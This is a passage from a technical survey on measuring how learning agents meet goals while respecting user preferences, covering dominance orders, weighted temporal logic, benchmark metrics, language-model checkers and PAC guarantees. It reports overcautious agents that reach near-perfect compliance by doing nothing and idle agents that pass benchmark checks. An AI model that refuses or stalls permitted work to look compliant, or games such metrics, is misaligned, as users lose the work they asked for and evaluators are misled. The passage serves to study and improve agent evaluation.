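| Coin toss between the two | 45% | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| Careless coin toss | 40% | 40% | 20% |

One policy *dominates* another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or a better one, and for at least one outcome it is more likely to. The ordinary coin toss dominates the careless one because it is more likely to produce each type of ladder. But neither "always planks" nor "always storage" dominates the other, since each is more likely than the other to produce one type of ladder. If these are the robot's best routes, every random mixture of the two is also undominated, so there are infinitely many undominated policies.

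If the user found both ladders equally good, the two outcomes would merge into one, "a ladder", and "always storage" would be better, by 95% to 90%. When the outcomes are incomparable, that five-point difference doesn't determine which choice is better.

There is more than one way to define dominance, and the definitions can disagree. One of the numerical examples by Rahmani and colleagues looks like this when applied to the garden:

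| Outcome | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tulips first, then another type (best) | 0% | 30% |
| Two types, but not tulips first | 50% | 20% |
| Only tulips | 30% | 0% |
| Anything else (worst) | 20% | 50% |

Both policies have a 50% chance of getting either the best outcome or "two types", and a 30% chance of getting either the best outcome or "only tulips". The *weak* order also compares the chance of the best outcome, so Y dominates X. The *weak\** order instead compares the chance of avoiding the worst outcome, so X dominates Y. The *strong* order compares both chances, and neither policy dominates. The choice of order therefore reflects an attitude to risk, and a designer who chooses without asking the user may get the reverse of the ranking the user would have wanted.

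The system finds undominated policies by turning each of these chances into a separate objective. A policy is undominated if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Rahmani and colleagues note that computing all such policies is generally infeasible, so a program has to compute some of them or approximate the set. The user can then pick from a few examples, which may be easier than stating a complete ranking in advance.

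### Learning weights from rankings

*Weighted signal temporal logic* is a compromise between strict priority and a plain sum. In ordinary signal temporal logic, the score of an "and" formula is the smallest score among its parts, and the score of an "or" formula is the largest. The weighted version first multiplies each part's score by a positive weight.

Suppose a robot should stay at least one metre from people and arrive within 60 seconds, but a crowded corridor makes it impossible to do both. On run E, it comes within 0.8 metres of someone and arrives on time. On run F, it keeps its distance and arrives 10 seconds late. If the penalty is w per metre too close and 1 per second late, E scores −0.2w and F scores −10. E is better if w is below 50, and F is better if it is above 50.

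The user can rank runs instead of choosing w directly. If they rank F above E, w must be above 50. If they also prefer a run whose closest approach is 0.9 metres over one that is 8 seconds late, then −0.1w must be higher than −8, so w must be below 80. With more parts and more runs, an optimiser searches for weights that reproduce the whole ranking.

Positive weights can't change a score from negative to positive, so a run that violates the formula always ranks below one that satisfies it, regardless of the user's rankings. This keeps the robot from trading away a safety rule it could have followed.

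Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, examined which rankings such weights can produce. In one example, a formula requires two margins to be positive. Suppose they are distance and time. Runs A, B, C and D have distance margins of 8, 2, 1/2 and 1/8, and time margins of 1/8, 1/2, 2 and 8. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking:

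| Time weight ÷ distance weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| above 16 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 to 16 | B, A, C, D |
| 1 to 4 | B, C, A, D |
| 1/4 to 1 | C, B, D, A |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | C, D, B, A |
| below 1/16 | D, C, B, A |

These are six of the 24 possible rankings. (Karagulle and colleagues list seven, but no ratio of the weights produces a seventh.) No weights can represent a user whose two favourites are the extremes, A and D. A larger weight makes a part count for more when the robot violates it, but for less when the robot satisfies every part. So with a very large time weight, the runs in the table are in order of distance, because the weighted time margin is almost never the smaller of the two.

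The way the formula is written also affects which rankings are possible. If the designer writes the same formula twice, joins the copies with "or" and gives each copy its own weights, all 24 rankings become possible. Joining them with "and" adds just as many weights but no new rankings. Both versions accept the same runs as the original formula.

In a robot navigation test, a realistic formula could not produce every ranking of a set of similar runs, although larger sets exist for which it could. Karagulle and colleagues provide a program that checks whether a given formula can produce every ranking of a given set of runs. If it cannot, the designer can rewrite the formula before asking anyone to rank the runs.

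## How are goal achievement and preference satisfaction measured separately?

For each run, a tester records whether the agent reached the goal and whether it respected the preference, then counts the runs in which it did both. The joint count is needed because two agents with the same separate totals can differ widely in how often they achieve both in the same run.

### Same rates, different agents

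Suppose a tester runs two ladder robots 100 times each:

| Result of the run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the ladder and stays out of storage | 55 | 70 |
| Delivers the ladder but enters storage | 30 | 15 |
| Stays out of storage but delivers nothing | 15 | 0 |
| Enters storage and delivers nothing | 0 | 15 |

These counts give four rates:

- The *goal rate* is the share of all runs that reach the goal. It is 85% for both agents.
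- The *preference rate* is the share of all runs that respect the preference. It is 70% for both agents.
- The *joint rate* is the share of all runs that do both. It is 55% for A and 70% for B.
- The *preference rate among successful runs* is the joint rate divided by the goal rate. It is about 65% for A and 82% for B.

In general, if the goal rate is g and the preference rate is p, the joint rate lies between max(0, g + p − 1) and min(g, p). It can't be higher than either rate, because every run that achieves the goal and satisfies the preference counts towards both. For the lower limit, 85 deliveries and 70 runs without a storage visit add up to 155, so at least 55 of the 100 runs must have both. Agents A and B are at the two ends of this range.

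Multiplying the two rates gives 59.5%, but that is the joint rate only if success and compliance are independent. In practice they are often related. For example, a robot that cuts through storage is more likely to deliver, while one that gets stuck in a corner avoids storage but delivers nothing.

If either rate is 100%, the joint rate equals the other one. The "preference aligned" column in Soni and colleagues' table is a joint rate, because it counts only runs in which the robot also delivered the ladder. Every robot in the table delivered it on all ten maps, so here the joint rate equals the preference satisfaction rate. A robot that stood still on every map would have scored 0 in this column, even though it never entered storage.

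### Doing nothing

A robot that never moves has a preference rate of 100% if the preference is to avoid something and the robot starts somewhere permitted. Its goal rate and joint rate are 0. (It would fail a preference such as "visit the charger first", which requires an action.)

Some real agents come close to this. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that operate a computer. On one group of tasks, adding general safety instructions raised the compliance rate from 93.2% to 100% but cut the success rate from 22.7% to 2.3%. The change would have looked like an improvement if only compliance had been measured.

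An agent can also break few rules because it is incompetent. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that work in web browsers under rules such as asking before they delete a record. One agent completed 12.8% of its tasks overall and 10.3% without breaking a rule. The gap was smaller than for the other agents, which Levy and colleagues attribute to this agent seldom getting far enough for a rule to apply.

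An agent that does nothing can pass some goal checks. *τ-bench*, a customer-service test by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), compares the company's database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. When the correct response is to refuse a refund, the database should not change, so an idle agent passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that an empty run satisfied 5 of 115 retail tasks. These passes also raise the idle agent's joint rate, so testers should include a do-nothing agent as a baseline.

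*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) separates caution from idleness by using two versions of each task that differ in one fact, such as whether a manager has approved a payment. The agent chooses between checking first, acting directly and doing nothing, and a program carries out the same choice in both versions. Acting directly succeeds in the approved version and breaks the rule in the unapproved one. Doing nothing breaks no rule in either version, but it fails the approved one, where there was no reason to hold back.

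### One run, several scores

Each of the 375 tasks in ST-WebAgentBench comes with one or more rules, which the benchmark calls policies. For task t, let Cₜ be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and let V(t, d) be the number of violations of type d, such as acting without consent. With T tasks in total, the main measures are:

completion rate = (1/T) Σ Cₜ

completion under policy = (1/T) Σ Cₜ × 1[no violations of any type in task t]

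risk ratio for type d = Σ V(t, d) / (number of policies of type d)

The sums run over all tasks, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Completion under policy is the fraction of tasks that the agent completes without violating any policy. The risk ratio also counts violations in failed runs, and an agent can keep it at zero by doing nothing.

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, gives partial credit. Each preference i receives a score rᵢ between 0 and 1. With n preferences, a finished run has

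outcome score = 1[goal met] × (1/n) Σ rᵢ

A *perfect outcome* requires an outcome score of exactly 1. Some preferences are flexible, so an agent that fails to meet one still earns partial credit.

Suppose an agent reaches the goal and meets three of four preferences. The two sets of formulas score this run as follows:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Completion | 1 |
| Completion under policy | 0 |
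| Risk ratio, if all four are policies of one type and the agent breaks one once | 0.25 |
| Outcome score, if the unmet preference is strict | 0.75 |
| Outcome score, if it is flexible and still earns 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Perfect outcome | 0 |

The same average outcome score can correspond to different joint rates. A hundred runs like this one, with a strict preference unmet, average 0.75 and include no perfect outcome, but 75 perfect runs and 25 runs that score 0 have the same average. On the travel tasks in *ACCORD*, one model had an average outcome score of 0.80 but a perfect outcome in only 13% of runs. Each travel task has about 11 preferences, so an agent has many chances to miss one.

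The benchmark's table also averages outcome scores only over the runs that finished in time. One model's outcome score rose from 0.644 to 0.703 when its prompt told it to consider whether to ask the user a question before each step, but the share of runs it finished fell from 72% to 56%. If unfinished runs are counted as 0, its average fell from 0.464 to 0.394. The preference rate among successful runs has the same weakness, because an agent can raise it by failing the tasks where compliance is difficult.

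To give partial credit, the tester has to know what the user would accept. In *ACCORD*, if the user's first choice is unavailable, the agent gets full credit for meeting an agreed fallback. For the ladder robot on a map without planks, the tester has to decide in advance whether fetching the broken ladder counts as a full success, a partial one or a failure.

### Goals reached by breaking the rule

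The goal rate minus the joint rate is the share of all runs that reach the goal but violate the preference. This is 30% for agent A and 15% for agent B. *HarmonyGuard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to measure how far an agent relies on violations to complete tasks.

*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) defines the success rate and the joint rate in the usual way but interprets the gap between them in the opposite way. It says that a large gap means the agent is "safe but ineffective", and that a small gap with a low joint rate means frequent violations. Its own results contradict this. On one set of tasks, the baseline agent had a success rate of 20.5% and a joint rate of 5.1%. The 15.4-point gap means that the agent broke a rule in about three quarters of the tasks it completed.

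An agent that is safe but ineffective has a gap close to zero, because it almost never reaches the goal while violating a preference. To detect such an agent, a tester can subtract the joint rate from the preference rate, which gives the share of runs that comply without reaching the goal. This share is 15% for agent A and 0% for agent B. It was 97.7% for the cautious computer agent in *SafePred*.

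The goal rate g, the preference rate p and the joint rate j together determine the whole table of results. The share of runs that neither reach the goal nor respect the preference is 1 − g − p + j. For agent B, this is 1 − 0.85 − 0.70 + 0.70 = 0.15.

### Counting violations

The rates above classify each run only as compliant or noncompliant, so a robot that cuts across one corner of storage counts the same as one that spends the whole run there. Counting violations can distinguish the two, but the tester has to decide whether to count visits or time steps. A robot that enters storage once and stays for four steps has one violation by the first count and four by the second.

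An average count also does not show how many runs contain a violation. An average of one per run could mean one violation in every run, or 100 violations in a single run out of 100. A very low average does limit how many runs can contain one. If the average is 0.02, at most 2% of runs contain a violation, because each run with a violation adds at least one to the total.

When there are several rules, repeated violations of one that is easy to break can dominate the count. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied language models that pose as customers to find out which of 20 rules a flight-booking agent will break. One untrained model provoked 620 violations per 100 conversations, but these involved only seven rules, and three of the seven accounted for 88% of the violations. Mishra and colleagues therefore also report how many different rules the agent broke. When training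 their own testers, they give full credit for the first violation of a rule in a conversation, half for the second and none for later ones.

Counting the distinct rules an agent breaks doesn't measure how often it breaks them, so a rule broken once in 50 conversations counts as much as one broken in all 50. For a strict preference, the natural measure is the share of runs with any violation. For a mild one, such as keeping noise down, the amount or duration of the violation matters more. A measure of the degree of satisfaction, such as the robustness score from signal temporal logic, can then be more useful than a count or a yes-or-no result.

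### Rules and language models as checkers

A program can decide whether a run complied. For the ladder robot, it can run the formula's automaton on the recorded trajectory, using the robot's true position. Levy and colleagues use programs to check, for example, whether an agent opened a forbidden page or took steps in the wrong order. To check whether the agent asked for permission, their program compares the agent's message with a template and allows small differences in wording, so an agent that asks properly but in very different words could fail.

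For the shopping tasks, *ACCORD* uses a language model to decide whether a product meets each preference, because a simple text comparison would treat "XL" and "extra-large" as different sizes. The travel tasks have structured data on prices and features, so a program can check the preferences exactly.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated customer-service desk. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one deliberate fault each. There were six types of fault. A program with eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. It missed cases where the agent looked up an order again instead of reading the refund policy, because no rule required reading the policy. It also missed invented promises in the final message, because it did not read the message.

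The raw detection rates greatly overstate how well a language model found faults when it was given only the customer's request and the final message. Four types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the message unchanged. The model flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the correct runs, but it still missed most of the invented promises. The model was small and older, so current models may do better with the full record, but no model can detect a fault that doesn't change anything it is given.

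When violations are rare, a checker can agree with people on most runs and still miss most violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of three models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, as a checker. On 30 runs from one benchmark, the committee agreed with the human verdict 24 times, or 80%, but it found only one of the five violations and raised two false alarms. A checker that called every run compliant would have agreed 25 times. The violation rate was 10% by the committee's verdicts and 17% by the human verdicts. The human labels were also uncertain, as the two annotators initially disagreed on three runs.

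How well a language model judges an agent's behavior depends on the rule it is checking. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement between models and people on whether a coding agent had, for example, damaged its working environment. The models struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions through long logs. Mishra and colleagues used a language model to check four rules that involved judging meaning, such as whether the agent had obtained explicit confirmation. People agreed almost perfectly with each other on these rules, but the model's agreement with people was close to chance.

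The record may also lack facts the checker needs. For example, an email can look harmless unless the checker knows that the recipient has left the company. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested checkers on such cases. A checker that read only the content was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 93.0% for one that also had the relevant facts about the organisation.

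Even a program that applies its rules perfectly may have the wrong rules. Zhu had a second, separately written program check 1,200 test cases, and its results matched the expected ones every time. As Zhu points out, this shows that the two programs implement the same specification, not that the specification matches what people mean by the policy. A tester can look for wrong rules by having people review a sample of runs, including ones the program passed.

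### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an agent complies with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that it complies in all ten of ten runs is p¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 74%. Ten successes in ten runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that p is at least about 74%.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the violation rate q when n runs contain no violations. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n for large n:

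| Runs without a violation | 10 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit on the violation rate | 26% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

To confirm a limit of 1% on the violation rate, a tester needs about 300 runs without a violation. One violation raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the tester would then need about 470 runs in total.

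Mohammadi gives a slightly higher limit of 3.6% for zero false alarms in 100 runs because the calculation uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. This small uncertainty can matter. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real runs had faults and the false alarm rate were 3.6%, only 55% of the runs flagged by the step-by-step checker would be faulty.

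The uncertainty in a rate depends on the number of runs used to calculate it. If an agent reaches the goal in ten of 100 runs and complies in all ten, the upper limit on the violation rate among successful runs is 26%, not the 3% that 100 compliant runs would give. Comparisons between agents need even more data. Agents A and B differ by 15 points in their joint rates, but with 100 independent runs each, the 95% interval for the true difference is about 2 to 28 points.

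Repeating a task doesn't provide independent evidence about other tasks. Zhu ran 48 tasks five times with each of four models, which gave 960 results per condition but still covered only 48 tasks. The uncertainty estimate therefore has to account for the similarity of results from the same task. In the ladder task, if moves never fail and the policy is deterministic, 1,000 runs on one map will all be identical.

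Repeating a task helps measure consistency, but the score depends on how the tester combines the attempts. Levy and colleagues count a task as successful if any of three attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. If an agent has a 50% chance of a compliant success on each independent attempt, the first method gives 87.5% for three attempts and the second gives 12.5%, while a user who sends the robot out once should expect 50%.

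To evaluate a training method rather than one trained agent, the tester also has to train several agents, because two training runs can produce different policies. The tester learns little about what the next run will produce by testing one agent a thousand times.

### Old maps and new ones

Soni and colleagues tested their robot on the same ten maps it trained on, and they report no results on others. On those ten maps, one run each is enough if the robot's moves and choices involve no chance. The 74% limit would apply to new maps only if the ten had been a random sample that the robot had not trained on. The perfect score shows that the method can teach a robot to avoid storage on maps it trained on.

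On a new map, the classifier has to recognise storage and the policy has to find a compliant route. If the classifier fails because storage looks different there, the robot might still deliver every ladder, keeping the goal rate at 100% while the joint rate falls to 0. Testers should report all the rates separately for training maps and new ones.

Some new tasks differ more from the old ones than others do. In the *SkillHarness* experiments, Chen and colleagues let agents learn from one set of tasks and tested them on others, but both sets used the same websites. This is like moving the planks and the storage area around the same grid, which doesn't test how the robot would do in a larger building with several storage rooms.

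The designer also must not use the test maps to make design decisions. Suppose the designer tries ten penalties for entering storage and keeps the one with the highest joint rate on the test maps. That rate is probably too high, because the designer picked the penalty partly for its luck on those maps. Zhu avoids this by using 20 pairs of tasks for development, 20 for validation and a separate 60 for the final test. A designer of ladder robots could likewise choose the penalty on one set of maps and measure the final joint rate on a separate set.

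## What can be guaranteed about a learned policy?

If a preference has a time limit, a designer can calculate in advance how much training makes a nearly optimal policy very likely. If it covers the unlimited future, as "never enter storage" does, no fixed amount of training is enough for every environment, unless the designer already knows something about the environment's probabilities. A designer who knows all of these probabilities can use a program to calculate exactly how likely a finished policy is to comply. Test runs can't replace this calculation because they provide evidence only about runs of the length tested.

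### Probably approximately correct

The standard guarantee is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps of experience it gets may depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the designer doesn't know them.

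Suppose ε is 0.05, δ is 0.01, and the best possible policy satisfies the ladder formula on 98% of runs. Training must then have at least a 99% chance of producing a policy that satisfies the formula on at least 93% of runs. If slippery floors limit the best policy to 60%, a policy that satisfies the formula on 55% of runs still meets the guarantee. A PAC guarantee therefore limits, with high probability, how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one, but a policy that meets it may still break the preference often.

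Algorithms with this guarantee exist for ordinary discounted reward. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first 100 steps contribute at most 0.6% of the largest possible return, so the algorithm only has to learn about the near future.

### Two environments that look the same

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee in an unknown environment if and only if it is *finitary*. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps after which every run has satisfied or violated it for good. "Stay out of storage for the first two steps" is finitary, but "eventually deliver" is not, because a robot that has delivered nothing after a million steps may still deliver later.

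Their example uses two environments. In both, a robot starts in a state with two actions, left and right, and each attempt leaves it where it is with probability 1 − p. In the first environment, left otherwise leads to a good state and right to a bad state. In the second, the actions are swapped. The user wants the robot to reach the good state eventually. A robot that always picks the correct action will get there with certainty, however small p is, because it can keep trying. A robot that always picks the wrong one will end up in the bad state.

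Until the robot leaves the starting state, both environments produce identical experience, so the algorithm can only guess which one it is in. The chance that N tries reveal the answer is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Yang and colleagues use this to show that N must be at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p):

| p | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1,000 tries reveal the answer | 99.996% | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
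| Tries needed for δ = 0.1, at least | 160 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 1.6 million |

A larger N doesn't solve the problem. If p is one in a billion, a million tries have the same 0.1% chance of revealing the answer.

"Never reach the bad state" is no easier to learn in these environments, even though a single visit proves a violation. The robot is certain to reach one of the two states eventually, so it avoids the bad state forever only if it reaches the good one. The two wishes therefore have the same best policy, and the table applies to both. In general, a finite run can prove that an "eventually" formula is true but not that it is false, and the reverse holds for an "always" formula. Finitary formulas are those that a finite run can prove either true or false.

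Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

Agents can still learn to satisfy such formulas. Guo and colleagues' agents satisfied most of theirs on more than 95% of runs. But the theorem means that a designer who knows only the size of the environment can't work out in advance how much training will be enough.

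### Setting a time limit

The simplest way round the theorem is to change the wish to "deliver within 100 steps, and stay out of storage for those 100 steps".

This works because, with a deadline, events too rare to find in training are also too rare to matter much. Suppose the robot in the two environments has 1,000 steps to reach the good state. If p is one in a million, the correct action succeeds on only 0.1% of runs and the wrong one never does, so even a wrong guess is within 0.05 of the best policy. If p is 0.001, the choice matters much more (63% against 0%), but a few thousand tries will probably reveal which action is correct.

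*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition for learnability. An objective that scores runs is PAC-learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the run can change the score by no more than that tolerance. Objectives with a time limit and reward machines with discounting both meet this condition.

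A time limit does little harm in the ladder task, where the user wants the ladder soon anyway. It suits a robot that works for years less well, because the formula ignores everything after the last step. It can also make different requirements about unending behavior equivalent. With a time limit, "eventually stay at the charger for good" means the same as "keep coming back to the charger", because both require only that the robot be at the charger at the last step.

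### Discounting the formula

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the operators of LTL but gives early events more weight. With a discount factor λ, "eventually p" is worth λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n. "Always p" is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first becomes false at step n, and 1 if p never becomes false. The paper shows that a PAC algorithm exists for all such formulas, provided every λ is below 1.

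However, the formula no longer means exactly what the user said. With λ = 0.99, a robot that first enters storage at step 500 scores 0.993 for "always stay out of storage", almost as much as one that never enters.

Combining wishes can also produce strange behaviour. As in signal temporal logic, joining two wishes with "and" gives the lower of their two values. Suppose the only ladder is in storage, and the robot needs eight steps from entering storage to delivering it. The robot scores highest by waiting outside until about step 65 and then going in, because both parts are then worth about 0.48. This would satisfy neither a user who wanted a strict ban on entering storage nor one who wanted the ladder without the wait.

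If a formula's operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. Using the same factor for all of them avoids this, and a reward machine can then represent the formula exactly.

### Knowing the smallest probability

A designer who knows that every possible transition has probability at least p_min can use repeated tries to rule out unseen transitions with high confidence. For example, if p_min is 0.01 and an action has never moved the robot in 459 tries, the designer can be 99% confident that it never will, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.01.

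*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a related quantity, the *recurrence time*, which is roughly how long a run takes to settle into the set of states it will keep visiting forever. The algorithm builds a model of the environment from experience and treats every action it has not tried often enough as certain to succeed, so the agent keeps trying such actions. Training stops once the current policy no longer leads to any of them within the recurrence time. The number of samples grows only polynomially with the recurrence time and the other inputs.

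Someone still has to know the recurrence time. Perez and colleagues derive an upper limit on it from p_min, but with ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that limit is about 740 billion steps.

A known p_min is a reasonable assumption in a simulator whose designer chose the probabilities, but it is much harder to justify for a real robot, whose gripper might fail once in a hundred tries or once in a million. The risk limits proven for shields also depend on known probabilities or on assumptions about the data.

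*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) replaces this knowledge with a series of guesses. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that p_min is 1/2ᵏ, and it halves ε and δ at each stage. If the true value is one in a million, the guess becomes valid at stage 20. Later, ε falls below the gap between the best policy and the best suboptimal one, so any policy within ε of the best is optimal. The failure probabilities across all stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm fails at only finitely many stages. After some stage it returns only optimal policies, but the user can't tell when it has reached that stage.

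In tests on nine standard problems, the policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2. On one of these problems, the policy was good long before the algorithm could confirm it, because the upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

### When discounted reward favours the wrong policy

A designer could translate the formula into discounted reward, which does allow a PAC guarantee, but the best policy for the reward may not be the best one for the formula.

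Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a bridge or a lift. The bridge takes one step, but the robot falls off 10% of the time and can't try again. The lift always gets it there eventually, but after the robot has walked to it, it arrives with only a small probability q at each step. If the user wants the robot to reach the goal eventually, the lift is better, with a success rate of 100% against 90%. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the expected returns are:

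| Discount factor | Bridge | Lift, q = 0.05 | Lift, q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

A discount factor of 0.999 is high enough for the faster lift but not for the slower one. Whatever factor the designer picks, a slow enough lift will make the agent take the bridge.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this with a similar example. If the designer must choose the rewards and discount factor before knowing the transition probabilities, then for some probabilities, a policy that maximises the reward will not be the best one for "eventually reach the goal". This is true even if the reward can depend on the entire history. Some translations preserve the best policy when the discount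 factor is high enough, but how high depends on the unknown probabilities. Setting the discount factor extremely close to 1 as a precaution tends to make learning slow and unstable.

This matters less to a user in a hurry, who may well prefer the bridge to a lift that takes 1,000 steps on average. The formula "eventually reach the goal" doesn't express that preference.

### Rewarding the long run

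Another option is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. If the robot receives 1 at every step after it reaches the goal, a successful run averages 1, however late the robot gets there. The bridge is then worth 0.9 and the lift 1, as the formula requires.

Many formulas also require the reward to have memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current step, a car that visits once and then stays home forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never leaves home. A reward machine that counts visits can distinguish them by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

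Le and colleagues prove that every LTL formula has such a translation to average reward, and that the translation doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. Their algorithm finds the best policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems. Average reward doesn't allow a PAC guarantee either, so the user has no assurance about the policy after any given number of steps.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from a single run, without building a model or returning the agent to a starting state. The paper proves that the method converges. The method can also maximise a second average reward among the policies that satisfy the formula. In the paper's tests, it reliably reached the best policy, including on tasks where earlier methods failed.

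The method covers only *absolute liveness* formulas. If a run satisfies such a formula, adding any finite sequence of events before it leaves the formula true. "Keep coming back to the charger" qualifies, but "never enter storage" does not, because one early visit makes it false. The closest substitute is "from some point on, never enter storage", which allows any finite number of visits first. The convergence proof also requires an environment in which the agent can essentially always return to where it was, so it wouldn't cover a robot that can fall down the stairs and be unable to climb back up.

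### Checking a finished policy

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a program can calculate the probability that a particular policy satisfies a formula. This is called *probabilistic model checking*, and it works the same way however the agent was trained:

1. The program combines the environment with the formula's automaton and follows the policy in every state. No choices remain, only probabilities, so the result is a *Markov chain*.
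2. It finds the sets of states that a run can never leave and in which it keeps visiting every state. Every run ends up in one of these sets with probability 1. The automaton shows whether staying there satisfies the formula.
3. It gives the satisfying sets the value 1 and the others the value 0. For every other state, it solves x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′), where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy.

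Suppose the ladder robot must pass a wet corner. On each attempt, it gets past with probability 0.8, slips into storage with probability 0.05 and stays where it is with probability 0.15. If the rest of the route is safe, the probability x that the robot completes the route without entering storage satisfies x = 0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.15x, so x = 0.8 / 0.85, or about 94.1%. The calculation is exact and accounts for runs in which the robot gets stuck for a very long time, which a tester might never see.

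The ladder task has at most 2,352 combined states, so a computer can solve the equations easily. The method becomes impractical when there are too many states to list, as with raw camera images. Long formulas can also be a problem, because the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

### When the model is wrong

The result is exact only for the model, and a tiny error in the model can reverse it. Suppose a patrolling robot has a one in 100,000 chance of slipping into storage at each step, but this chance is zero in the model because nobody has seen it happen. The program then reports a 100% probability that the robot will never enter storage. The true probability over an endless run is 0%, because the robot will slip sooner or later. If the requirement covers only 1,000 steps, the true probability is 99.0%, so the same error hardly matters.

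An error in the model can also lead a program to choose a useless policy. In an example from the 2021 paper by Alur and colleagues, one action keeps the agent safe forever and the other always breaks the rule. If the model gives each action a small probability δ of the opposite result, repeating the safe action appears certain to fail eventually, while the other action appears to succeed with probability δ. The best policy in the model therefore takes the action that always fails in reality, however small δ is.

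Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that samples can't fully replace a known model for certifying that a fixed policy reaches its goal with probability 1. A certificate gives each state a nonnegative number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the agent reaches the goal. One natural choice is the expected number of remaining steps, which falls by exactly 1 per step on average. But for any number of samples fixed in advance, the only transition to the goal may be so rare that the samples miss it.

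With a known p_min, an algorithm can learn a model accurate enough for the certificate to hold in the real environment. If η is the total error in the model's probabilities and B is the largest expected number of remaining steps, the number still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average. The certificate is therefore sure to hold if η is below 1/B. Akshay and colleagues tested this on seven small environments, including these four:

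| Environment | B | η | Guaranteed fall per step | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 15.7 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Cycle with a bottleneck | 82.5 | 0.02 | none | 0.783 |
| 100 states | 10,667 | 0.01 | none | 0.958 |

The certificates held in all seven environments, although the formula guaranteed this in only four. The formula is conservative because it assumes that the entire error affects the worst possible state. But each environment had only one set of errors, so the results don't show how often a certificate would hold without the guarantee. The method also covers only reaching a goal. Akshay and colleagues leave to future work formulas that combine reaching with avoiding, such as the ladder formula.

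## Do language-model agents keep to the preferences users state?

Language-model agents follow most individual preferences, but when a task comes with several, they often miss at least one or fail to finish the task. Training with a reward can make this better or worse, depending on what the reward measures.

### The preference arrives as text

A user gives a language-model agent a preference in ordinary words, such as "ask me before you delete anything", along with the task. Nobody converts the preference into a formula or retrains the agent. The user also doesn't have to label examples of deleting, because the model learned what the word means from its training text.

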